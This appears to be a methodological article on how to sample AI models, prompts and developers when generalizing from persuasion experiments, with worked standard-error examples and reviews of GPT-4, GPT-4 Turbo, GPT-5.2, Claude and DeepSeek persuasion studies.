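With two AI models, recruiting 25 times as many people barely reduces the true standard error. It can never fall below 3/√2, or 2.12 points, because the choice of models alone contributes that much. The standard error that counts only people falls from 0.79 to 0.16, so the result looks more certain even though its false-positive rate rises from 49% to 88%, which is the problem Clark warned about with words. Testing 20 models with the original 2,000 people per arm more than halves the true standard error.

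These are false positives for the claim that AI has an effect on average. The smaller standard error is correct for the narrower claim that these two models had an average effect on the people they talked to.

In lme4, the analysis is `lmer(rating ~ ai + (0 + ai | model), data = d)`, where `ai` is 1 for people who talked to an AI model and 0 for the control group. The `0 +` removes the random intercept, so the random effect of AI model applies only to people who talked to one. People in the control group still need a value in the `model` column, which can be any placeholder.

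### Sampling prompts as well

AI models are not the only stimuli in these experiments. If the conclusion is meant to cover more than one way of instructing a model, the prompts are a sample too. Suppose that m AI models each use the same k prompts, so that models and prompts are crossed. Let ω be the standard deviation of the effect between prompts, and φ the standard deviation due to particular prompts working especially well or badly with particular models. The standard error becomes:

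SE² = 2σ²/n + τ²/m + ω²/k + φ²/(mk)

Adding models does not reduce ω²/k. The following standard errors assume 20 AI models, 2,000 people per arm, σ = 25, τ = 3, ω = 2 and φ = 1.

| Prompts | Different prompts in total | SE |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all models | 1 | 2.26 |
| The same eight prompts for all models | 8 | 1.26 |
| One prompt for each model, all different | 20 | 1.15 |
| Eight prompts for each model, all different | 160 | 1.05 |

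A study of 20 models with a single prompt is no more precise here than the earlier study of two models, which ignored prompts. The standard error then falls as the total number of different prompts rises, even from the second row to the third, where each model has fewer prompts. Judd and colleagues prove a similar result for people and targets. If everyone gives the same number of responses, a design with different targets for each person always has more power than one with the same targets for everyone.

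If each model has its own prompt, researchers can't separate the effects of models from the effects of prompts, but their estimate of the average effect across both is still valid as long as prompts are assigned to models at random. A researcher who also wants to know how much of the variation comes from each should use several prompts with every model.

Live conversations usually don't need their own term in the statistical model, because the differences between them are already part of the variation among people, but a generated essay that many people read should be included as another sampled factor, crossed with people. Judd and colleagues have seen published analyses that wrongly treat shared stimuli as if each person had a separate set, which in effect ignores the variation among stimuli.

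The full equation grows quickly as factors are added. It has seven variances when people and AI models are random factors, and fifteen when prompts are crossed with both. Few experiments can estimate them all. Judd and colleagues generally favour including every term the design allows, but accept dropping complex interactions that are probably negligible if the software cannot find a solution. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how well seven AI models perform in 54 languages on about 18 benchmarks, includes only the interactions between pairs of factors. It has only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language, so a three-way interaction would have been indistinguishable from noise.

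### The ceiling on power

Judd and colleagues show that when the number of targets stays fixed, a real effect may go undetected no matter how many participants a study has, contrary to what researchers usually assume. In their example, everyone responds to every target, and half of the targets belong to each condition. In an AI study with this design, each person might talk to four open models and four proprietary ones.

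The difference between the conditions is half a standard deviation, written d = 0.5, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. The power to detect it depends mainly on the noncentrality parameter, which is roughly the average t-statistic the study would produce, or the true difference divided by its standard error. If the total variance is 1, and V is the proportion of it due to targets, meaning σ²(T) + σ²(T×C), then:

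noncentrality = d / (2√(A/N + V/q))

Here q is again the number of targets, and A combines the variances that involve people, including the noise in single responses. As N grows, A/N shrinks towards zero, but V/q stays the same. The noncentrality parameter therefore approaches d√q / (2√V). For 8 targets that account for 10% of the variance, this is 0.5 × 2.83 / (2 × 0.316), or about 2.24.

| Targets | Variance due to targets | Limit of the noncentrality parameter | Highest possible power |
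|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 2.24 | about 46% |
| 8 | 30% | 1.29 | about 20% |
| 32 | 10% | 4.47 | about 99% |
| 32 | 30% | 2.58 | about 70% |

The last column is calculated from the limit and the number of targets, for a two-sided test at the 5% level. With eight targets, a study with unlimited participants would miss a medium effect more often than not. If the targets vary a lot, even 32 are too few to reach the usual goal of 80% power. The variation among people affects only how quickly power approaches its maximum as participants are added.

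The same limit applies when each person talks to one AI model and the models differ between conditions. In such nested designs, researchers can get past the limit by adding models, because every new model also brings new people, but not by adding people to the existing models. Judd and colleagues point out that a researcher with 300 people and 10 targets will generally gain more from 10 extra targets than from 10 extra people, if the two vary about equally. Yet psychologists tend to use few targets. One large review of research on judging deception found an average of 80 participants and only 12 targets per study.

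Power also rises if the targets are more alike. Psychologists who study faces often edit out beards and other distinctive features for this reason, but their results then apply only to similarly edited faces. A researcher who tests only the newest models from three large companies would probably also reduce τ, but would learn less about other models.

### What fails with two to five models

The standard errors above take τ as known. In practice a researcher has to estimate it from the tested models, and a handful of models provide very little information about how much models differ. Suppose the measured effects of the tested models have a standard deviation of 3 points, and enough people took part that each effect has almost no error. If the effects of AI models follow a normal distribution, the intervals are as follows.

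| AI models | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Interval for the average model | 95% interval for τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | ± 27 points | 1.3 to 96 |
| 3 | 4.3 | ± 7.5 points | 1.6 to 19 |
| 5 | 2.8 | ± 3.7 points | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 20 | 2.1 | ± 1.4 points | 2.3 to 4.4 |

The multiplier is the number of standard errors the interval extends on each side of the estimate. It is 1.96 in large samples, but it depends on the degrees of freedom, which count the independent pieces of information about the variation. Here they equal the number of models minus one. Two models provide only one difference, which could be small by luck, so the interval has to be very wide. Adding a fifth model narrows the interval far more than adding a twentieth.

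Software can also estimate τ as zero when it isn't. In the earlier example with two AI models and 2,000 people per arm, the true value is 3, but in about one study in five the two models' results would by chance be so similar that the estimate would be exactly zero. The software would then report a standard error of about 0.79 instead of 2.26, and the researcher might conclude that the choice of model does not matter. With five models, the estimate would be zero in about 4% of studies.

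The three-person example from Baayen and colleagues has a similar problem. They built the data so that the benefit of a short delay differed from person to person, with a standard deviation of almost 10 milliseconds. The software returned a correlation of exactly −1 between people's intercepts and slopes, a sign that the equation was too complex for the data. A test then found that giving everyone the same slope did not significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.23), and the simplified equation left out a real difference. A non-significant test of the variation among three or four AI models is equally weak evidence that they are alike.

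The number of models needed depends on the design. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests about 20 for a stable estimate of the variation between models. With fewer than five, he recommends treating the results as descriptions of the tested models only. He warns that no single cut-off works everywhere. These figures come from research on groups of people and are applied to AI models by analogy. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* uses six models, which is between five and 20. The estimated standard deviation between them is about 1.4 on the log-odds scale, but even if each model were measured perfectly, the 95% interval for that standard deviation would run from about 0.9 to 3.3.

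One remedy is a small-sample correction such as the Satterthwaite method, which estimates the degrees of freedom from the data and widens the interval to match. lmerTest, an add-on to lme4, applies it automatically. The correction reduces the risk of a false positive, but it cannot supply missing information, so with two models the interval may be too wide to be useful.

A researcher can instead use a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. Earlier experiments with many AI models might suggest that τ is close to 3 points. If the researcher treats it as exactly 3, the interval for the average of two models shrinks from ± 27 points to about ± 4.2. This improvement comes entirely from the prior, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence that the earlier experiments used similar models, people and topics. A more cautious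 prior would allow a range of values for τ and give a wider interval.

The last option is to treat the AI models as a fixed factor and make a narrower claim. With two models and 2,000 people per arm, the 95% interval for the average effect of those two models is about ± 1.5 points. This approach requires no estimate of τ and doesn't assume that hand-picked models behave like random draws, an assumption some researchers reject. The article should name both models and their versions in its conclusion, and report each model's effect separately so that later researchers can combine them with results from other models.

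## The dispute over whether random effects justify general claims

A mixed model gives an interval for a whole population of stimuli whether researchers sampled the stimuli at random or chose them for convenience. Psychologists disagree about how much to trust that interval when the stimuli were chosen for convenience. Some want more random effects, some want stimuli selected differently, and others say the average over stimuli is the wrong thing to estimate.

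### Claims broader than the test

Yarkoni (2020) argues in *The generalizability crisis* that a statistical test supports a verbal hypothesis only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. The hypothesis "Describing a face makes it harder to recognize" refers to all sorts of faces, descriptions and delays. But a statistical model whose only random factor is the participant refers only to other participants who see the same face under the same conditions.

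One of Yarkoni's examples is verbal overshadowing, in which describing a face makes people worse at recognizing it. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber did worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. In 2014 dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment and confirmed the effect. When people described the robber 20 minutes after the video, correct identifications fell by about 16 percentage points. But all the laboratories used the same video, so the large sample of people was tested on only one robbery.

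Yarkoni re-estimated the effect under different assumptions about how much it would vary with everything the laboratories had held constant, and the interval widened as the assumed variation grew. Suppose that sampling people and laboratories gives a standard error of 2 points and an interval from about 12 to 20. If the effect also varies between videos with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error becomes √(2² + 8²), or 8.2, and the interval for videos in general runs from about 0 to 32. Data from one video provide no evidence on whether 8 is the right figure, but leaving the variation between videos out of the analysis amounts to setting it to zero, which is hard to believe.

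Claims about AI can similarly be broader than their tests support. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that uses language models in place of human participants. Some researchers check a model against human data and then rely on it only for close variants of the task, such as a game with a different number of rounds. Others check a sample of tasks and conclude that a model can simulate behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

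### Stimuli chosen with a hypothesis in mind

The journal published 38 commentaries on Yarkoni's article. In one, *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips object to the statistical remedy. A random effect assumes that the tested stimuli differ from the population average only by chance. But researchers write or select their stimuli, often with the hypothesis in mind, so the set may systematically favour it. A variance term accounts for chance variation in sampling but does not correct this bias.

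Suppose that the true effects of all possible stimuli average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3, and that a researcher knows the material well enough to pick 20 stimuli from the upper half. Their effects will average about 5.4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The mixed model's interval will run from roughly 4.5 to 6.2, well above the true average. Testing more stimuli from the upper half would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The selection also hides most of the variation that the random effect is meant to measure.

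Bear and Phillips suggest adversarial teams, in which researchers who expect different results help choose the stimuli. In the example, if a sceptical team picked ten stimuli from the lower half and the original researcher picked ten from the upper half, the expected average would be 3 points again. This works only if the two sides are equally good at picking. They also have to agree beforehand on what belongs in the category, or the sceptics could choose stimuli to which the hypothesis was never meant to apply.

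Yarkoni's original article does not present random effects as a complete solution. It also recommends narrower conclusions, experiments designed to include more variation, riskier predictions and, for some questions, replacing statistical inference with qualitative work. Bear and Phillips's objection therefore counts more against the habit of adding a random effect and then claiming generality than against Yarkoni's diagnosis. Omitting a source of variation still makes an interval too narrow, even if including that source does not remove the bias.

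### A few varied stimuli, each with its own result

In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) give up the goal of estimating an average for stimuli nobody tested. They want researchers to choose stimuli for internal validity, to make sure that an effect occurs for the hypothesized reason and not because of a confound. In *Stimulus Plots*, a blog post about the article, Simonsohn (2025) says that five to ten stimuli can be more than enough for this in many situations. Earlier methodologists had called for dozens or even hundreds.

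The post reanalyzes a 2022 experiment that tested whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing if the wrongdoing was intentional. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of short stories, or vignettes. In one pair, Ross either brings illegal drugs to a party or gives in when a friend offers him some. The average ratings across all 20 pairs were 2.55 and 3.20 in the two conditions, a highly significant difference in the predicted direction.

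Simonsohn then looked at each pair separately. Only 11 of the 20 showed a significant effect on their own, and in nearly half, people judged the intentional and unintentional secrets about equally revealable. The largest effect came from a story in which John cuts himself, either to cope with emotional pain or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have wanted to reveal the first secret to get John help, which has little to do with punishing intentional wrongdoing. In the pair with the smallest effect, which went in the opposite direction, Kathy surprises her husband with opera tickets that she either kept secret for months or forgot to put on the calendar. Neither version is immoral. Neither of these problems is visible in the overall average. The explanations are guesses, as Simonsohn says, but a later experiment could test them.

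The count of 11 is weak evidence of variation by itself. If all 20 pairs had the same true effect and each had a 55% chance of reaching significance, about 11 would do so. A stimulus plot helps distinguish real variation from chance. One panel shows the two averages for each stimulus. The other sorts the differences between them from smallest to largest and adds a line showing the spread that chance alone would produce if all the true effects were equal. The line slopes upwards because some stimuli will show larger differences than others by luck.

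An average effect near zero can also hide opposite effects for individual stimuli. In a 2023 experiment, 105 students saw photographs of possible partners for a task, some in expansive "power poses" and some in constricted ones. The researchers reported that pose made no difference to whether students chose Black partners, whom they chose 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. Yet students chose one Black partner 47% of the time in a constricted pose and 13% in an expansive one, and pose had a significant effect, in one direction or the other, for about half of the Black partners. Simonsohn could not investigate why because the photographs were not in the article and the researchers did not share them on request.

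Simonsohn and his co-authors propose selecting stimuli with a procedure called Mix-and-Match, a form of stratified sampling in which a researcher divides the possible stimuli into groups by features that might matter and then takes some from each group. The researcher does this systematically, so that others can reproduce it, and reports the procedure on a disclosure form. Diversity matters more than number, because twenty stimuli that share a confound protect against it no better than one does. The twelve dilemmas in the risky-shift questionnaire shared a confound. Simonsohn (2025), in *LinkedOut*, makes the same criticism of an otherwise admired experiment on how LinkedIn users respond to requests from Black and white young men.

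Five to ten stimuli are enough to expose many confounds but too few to estimate the variation in a population well. Simonsohn and colleagues accept this because they are not trying to estimate that variation. A researcher who wants to say what AI does on average has a different aim, and so cannot cite their numbers to justify testing five models.

### Sampling situations as they occur in life

The psychologist Egon Brunswik demanded in the 1940s that findings generalize over stimuli, two decades before Coleman wrote about words. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) sums up his principle that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled. Brunswik accused psychologists of a "double standard" because they sampled people carefully but generalized freely to situations they had never sampled. A representative design draws its situations from the environment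 to which the conclusion will apply. In a study published in 1944, Brunswik interrupted a student at irregular moments in her daily life and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at.

Sampling requires a theory of which features of the environment matter. Hammond illustrates this with rat mazes. Psychologists of the 1930s usually built mazes in which one path always led to food and the other never did, although outside the laboratory few cues are completely reliable. Brunswik thought uncertainty was the feature the mazes lacked. In a 1939 experiment he made the reward probabilistic, showed that this affected learning, and found a threshold for the effect.

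Hammond reports two objections from experimental psychologists. Some said that sampling situations was impossible or difficult. Hammond expected technology to weaken this objection, since a researcher can, for example, replay real radar recordings to weather forecasters. Others said that they didn't want to generalize beyond the experiment, only to create the right conditions for testing a hypothesis. Hammond saw no way to resolve this disagreement and asked authors and editors to state which position they took. Simonsohn and colleagues state theirs openly. Most articles about AI influence cannot be defended with the second objection, because they discuss the public's exposure to AI and so make claims about conditions outside the experiment.

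### When items need no random effect

Some of the dispute concerns designs in which differences between stimuli cannot favour either condition. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that researchers have to consider the details of a design before choosing a test. Suppose an experiment tests whether people recognize "doctor" faster after "nurse" than after an unrelated word. With counterbalancing, half the participants see "doctor" after "nurse" and half see it after the unrelated word, as with every other target word. Each target word appears equally often in both conditions, so an easy word speeds up recognition equally in both. Matching is a less exact method that pairs each word in one condition with a word of similar length and frequency in the other.

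Schuurman (2011), in slides for a statistics seminar, reduces the argument to a rule. If researchers matched or counterbalanced carefully, F1, the test that counts only variation among people, is enough. If they could not, or are unsure how well they did, they should use min F′. The choice can decide whether an effect is significant. In Schuurman's example, an experiment on judgments of grammar with 48 sentences, one factor's effect was significant by F1 and nearly so by F2, but min F′ gave a p-value of 0.195.

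The rule does not cover cases where the size of the effect differs between stimuli, a problem Chang and Lane illustrate with ice cream and cake. Raaijmakers's *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses this problem in counterbalanced experiments where only some items show the effect. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a post on the blog Psychological Statistics, adds that a design which restricts the stimuli also restricts the population. For example, results from matched nouns and verbs extend only to nouns and verbs that have a match.

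For AI models, counterbalancing means that every model uses facts to persuade some people and stories to persuade others. F1 is enough for a conclusion about those models, but not about models in general, unless the researcher can show that the advantage of facts is nearly the same in all of them.

The blog also gives cases where one stimulus is enough, such as refuting a claim that something always happens, or testing a mass-produced chocolate bar that is nearly identical to all the others. Separate conversations with one dated version of a model are almost as similar to each other as the chocolate bars are, but researchers cannot assume that models from different companies are that similar.

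### Convenience samples of AI models

Researchers tend to test models that they can reach through a programming interface, that fit their budget and that readers will recognize. They could easily draw models at random from public repositories, which list very large numbers of open models. But hardly anyone talks to most of those models, so few people would be interested in an average over the whole list.

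The hypothesis can also influence which models and prompts researchers select. A researcher who expects AI to persuade may try several models in a pilot study and keep the ones that argue well. Prompts are even more prone to this bias, because researchers write them and usually revise them until the model does what they want. To counter it, two teams with opposite expectations could each nominate half the models and prompts from an agreed list. A simpler safeguard is to publish a selection rule before collecting data, such as "the default model of each of the eight most used chatbots on 1 March". This prevents researchers from choosing models by their results, although their expectations could still influence the choice of rule.

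A researcher concerned with internal validity would choose different models. Suppose a study compares AI models with human persuaders, and all the models write longer messages than the humans do. Adding one model instructed to be brief would help separate the effect of length from the effect of AI, whereas adding ten more long-winded models would not. A researcher using stratified selection might take models of several sizes from several developers, with long and short messages, and plot the effect of each one. This plot also needs a line showing what chance alone would produce. If ten models all have a true effect of 9 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5, the lowest and highest results will on average be about 6.7 and 11.3, so a ranking of the models would look informative but reflect only noise.

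### Shared ancestry and few developers

Researchers who use random effects normally assume that each sampled model provides independent information, but AI models are often related. Successive versions from one company may share training data and methods, and companies also build on each other's work. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models that it had trained on the output of its own model, R1. A study that included all of these would have fewer independent cases than models. The same is true of the ten open models in the first of Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion studies, because the researchers gave them all the same tuning.

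If models from one developer resemble each other, the variance between models has two parts: τ_D² for differences between developers, and τ_W² for differences between models within a developer. With D developers and m models in total, divided equally, the part of the squared standard error that comes from sampling models is:

SE² = τ_D²/D + τ_W²/m

Suppose a study uses 12 models from three developers, with a total standard deviation of 3 points and half of the variance between developers. Then SE² is 4.5/3 + 4.5/12, or 1.875, and the standard error is 1.37, compared with 0.87 if the 12 models are treated as independent. The study is as precise as one with 4.8 independent models, and adding a fourth developer would improve precision far more than adding a thirteenth model from one of the same three. The 95% confidence interval widens by an even larger factor because three developers leave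 only two degrees of freedom. It extends 5.9 points on each side of the average, compared with 1.9 points if the models were independent.

Adding developer as a random factor accounts only for ancestry shared within a company. It would miss the link between R1 and the versions of Qwen and Llama that were trained on its outputs. Outsiders also can't trace every link, because companies seldom publish all their training data. Unrecorded ancestry makes an interval too narrow in the way Yarkoni describes.

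The small number of developers can also make the problem easier. If a claim concerns only the ten chatbots that people use most, the population is finite, and a study that tests all ten has no uncertainty from sampling models. The researcher can treat the models as fixed and still make a general claim about that population. If the study tests eight of the ten, drawn at random, the usual correction multiplies the squared standard error due to models by 1 − 8/10. With τ at 3 points, that standard error falls from 1.06 to 0.47. The conclusion then applies only to those ten chatbots at that time, not to their successors.

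### Equal weights or weights by use

Even with a complete list of models, researchers must choose which average to report. Suppose people use only five chatbots, and a study measures each one's effect on opinion.

| Chatbot | Share of use | Effect (pp) | Share × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 | 3.60 |
| B | 20% | 8 | 1.60 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1.10 |
| D | 6% | 12 | 0.72 |
| E | 4% | 13 | 0.52 |

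With equal weights, the average effect is (6 + 8 + 11 + 12 + 13)/5, or 10 pp. Weighted by use, it is the sum of the last column, or 7.5 pp. The first figure is the average across chatbots, and the second is the average across conversations. Both are valid, but reporting 10 pp as the typical effect on users would overstate it by a third.

Brunswik's principle that situations should be sampled in proportion to how often people meet them supports weighting models by use. Equal weighting suits a question about the technology, such as whether training a model to be helpful tends to make it persuasive. But the equally weighted average depends on what counts as a separate model, so a company that releases six minor variants may be counted six times. Neither average suits a question about misuse, where chatbot E matters most.

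The weights also affect precision. If 4,000 people talk to the five chatbots in equal groups and each effect has a standard error of 1 pp, the equally weighted average has a standard error of 0.45 pp. The average weighted by use has a standard error of 0.64 pp because it depends mostly on chatbot A. These figures leave out the error from the control group. Assigning people to chatbots in proportion to their shares would reduce the standard error of the use-weighted average to 0.45 pp, so a researcher should choose the target population before recruiting anyone.

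Each chatbot's share of use is hard to find, and it depends on whether one counts users, messages or hours. For political persuasion, the relevant share is that of political conversations, which may not match overall use. People also choose their chatbots, so the users of A and E may differ in age, politics or trust in AI. An experiment that assigns people to chatbots at random measures how each chatbot affects the same mix of people. If trusting people are easier to persuade and mostly use E, the experiment will understate E's effect on its own users. Weighting by use will not correct this unless the researcher also knows who uses each chatbot.

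## Persuasion studies that tested one or two models

Several of the best-known experiments on AI persuasion tested a single model. Many had hundreds or thousands of participants and covered a wide range of topics, but as evidence about AI in general, they have what Wells and Windschitl call a functional sample size of one. Researchers have since repeated some of these experiments with other models and pooled others in a meta-analysis.

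### Hundreds of human debaters and one AI debater

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans through Prolific to debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Each ten-minute debate had an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half of the debates, the researchers gave one participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation to the opponent. There were 600 debates on 30 topics, with 150 for each combination of opponent type and access to personal information. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

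The main comparison is between GPT-4 with personal information and a human without it. People who debated GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the paper converts odds of 1.812 to 1 into a probability of 1.812/2.812 and reports that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. On the five-point scale, GPT-4's advantage averaged 0.36 points (0.12 to 0.60).

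Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human opponent, but the interval runs from −16.2% to 77.3%. The paper originally concluded that personalization made GPT-4 more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error in that comparison. By the corrected estimate, personalization raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the experiment does not establish that the personal information helped. In another debate experiment, *Tailored Truths* (2025), the personalized AI debater did worse than the plain one.

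The working paper *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) identifies the model as gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and prints the prompts. The prompts instruct the model to pretend to be in an online debate and to write only one or two sentences per turn. The personalized prompt also lists the opponent's characteristics and instructs the model to use them "astutely" without mentioning them.

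The human-human debates without personal information involved 300 people, so one unusually eloquent person makes little difference to the average. But every AI opponent was the same version of GPT-4 with the same short prompts. The study therefore supports fairly general conclusions about how ordinary people on Prolific perform in this format, but its conclusions about AI are limited to gpt-4-0613 with these prompts.

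### Conspiracy beliefs, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized the belief in a sentence, which participants rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). They rated the sentence again after three rounds of conversation with the model, which lasted about eight minutes on average. In the treatment group, the prompt told the model to "very effectively persuade" the participant to give up the belief, and included the participant's reasons and rating. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

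The two main experiments included 2,190 believers. In the first, the treatment reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), and the effect had not faded two months later. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). Because participants named their own theories, the experiments covered a wide range of topics, and the effect did not differ significantly between types of theory. But every conversation used GPT-4 Turbo, so in 2024 it was unknown whether other models would do as well.

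The same three researchers have since repeated the dialogues in two experiments, reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The first used a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and had no control group. Belief fell by 10.9 points (8.7 to 13.1) in the 333 people who had the standard dialogue. The second used GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and belief fell by 13.1 points more (9.7 to 16.5) with the standard dialogue than with an unrelated control conversation.

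The estimate for GPT-5.2 falls between the two original estimates for GPT-4 Turbo. This is good evidence that the effect did not depend on a quirk of GPT-4 Turbo, especially as the two models argued differently. About 16% of GPT-5.2's factual claims were logical inferences, such as how many people would have had to keep a secret, compared with 4% of GPT-4 Turbo's. But both models come from OpenAI, so the result does not show how well other developers' models would do.

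These experiments are a poor way to compare the two models. Among people who had the standard dialogue, belief fell by 14.6 points with GPT-5.2 and 10.9 with GPT-4 Turbo. But besides using a different model, the second experiment recruited about equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and used a broader definition of a conspiracy belief. Any of these changes could have affected how much belief fell.

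The researchers had planned a fairer test, with two preregistered conditions using Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 13B, open models from Meta, to run alongside the others. They also added an exploratory condition with GPT-3.5. They ran these three conditions only as a pilot and left them out of every analysis. The pilot had 173 people, or about 58 per model. If individual changes varied as much as in the standard dialogue, each model's average would have had an interval of about ±5 points, narrow enough to detect a complete failure but not a modest difference.

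Other repetitions changed the setting. The dialogues worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*). A separate team found that chatbots also reduced conspiracy beliefs about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*).

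Dialogues about new conspiracy theories had about half the original effect. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The dialogues reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with an unrelated conversation. Models had little evidence to cite that soon after the events, so the smaller effect may well be due more to the topics than to the models.

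Models differed most clearly when researchers told them to argue for conspiracy theories instead of against them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that this could increase people's belief, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do it. A model may therefore reduce conspiracy beliefs as effectively as its predecessor but barely increase them when told to promote them. The paper has also circulated as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, a title that is wrong about GPT-5.2 if readers take it to cover all models.

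### What a result about GPT-3 can mean now

Models can be outdated by the time a study of them is published. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 Americans. According to Stanford Sociology's summary of the paper, the experiments ran in late 2022 and used OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which were already old when the article appeared. Participants rated their support for a policy, such as a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, before and after reading a short message about it. Messages from the models changed attitudes more than neutral text did, and about as much as messages by members of the public.

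According to the abstract, "recent developments in AI" make it possible to produce persuasive political messages quickly, cheaply and on a massive scale. This claim about what is possible remains true, because later models cannot change what GPT-3 did in 2022. The experiments also give historians of the technology a starting point. But the finding that AI and ordinary people were about equally persuasive may not hold for later models, which have changed a great deal since 2022, while people's writing has probably changed little.

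The result is not necessarily a minimum for newer models. They plausibly persuade at least as well as GPT-3 when they produce persuasive text, but the experiments did not test this. Developers also change what their models will write, so a more capable model can have less effect on a particular task than an older one, as GPT-5.2's refusals show.

### What a second model adds

Testing a second model gives some information about whether the first was typical. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared two models with people who were paid extra for persuading others. In the first experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with one of 354 human persuaders or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version).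 For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6). Claude's advantage was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one.

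A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and did not clearly reproduce Claude's overall advantage over humans. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and humans 59.3%, a difference of 3.2 points (p = 0.073). DeepSeek had a significant advantage, of 6.5 points, only when it argued for the wrong answer. The reported t-statistic implies that the interval for the overall difference runs from about −0.3 to 6.7 points, so DeepSeek may have had no advantage or one almost as large as Claude's.

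The design makes it hard to compare the two models directly. The second experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first, using only the two types of question that both quizzes included. Claude's 7.6-point result also covers questions about future events, which the second quiz left out. The researchers also didn't randomly assign participants to the two experiments, so differences between the two groups of quiz takers could have affected DeepSeek's result.

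Even without these problems, two models are too few to estimate the average model's advantage precisely. The two advantages average 5.4 points, but treating the models as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about −23 to 33 points for the average model.

The second model is more useful for checking the patterns found with the first. Both models had a larger advantage over humans when misleading people than when helping them. Both also became less influential during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence stayed about the same. Claude began about 13 points above the humans and lost about 1.0 point with each further question, while DeepSeek began about 7 points above them and lost about 0.8. The decline came mainly from questions where the model argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people learned to distrust it.

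The DeepSeek results also complicated one explanation of Claude's success, in a way that a study of Claude alone could not have. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", than human persuaders did, and persuaders who used such words more often had more success. Claude's advantage might therefore have come partly from its confident language. But DeepSeek used these words even more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that other features of DeepSeek's messages made them less persuasive.

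### From the tested model to "AI"

The table compares the models in these four studies with the names that the papers use for them.

| Study | Models tested | Term in the title | Broadest term in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | GPT-4 | "GPT-4" | "AI-driven persuasion" |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | GPT-4 Turbo | "AI" | "generative artificial intelligence" |
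| *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | "LLM-generated messages" | "recent developments in AI" |
| Liu and colleagues, quizzes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 | "Large Language Models" | "Large Language Models" |

Three of the titles became more cautious between versions. In the debate study's title, "Large Language Models" became "GPT-4". The study of policy messages first appeared in 2023 as *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade Humans on Political Issues*. The quiz study was originally called *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Its present title begins with "When", which suits a study whose second model had no clear overall advantage.

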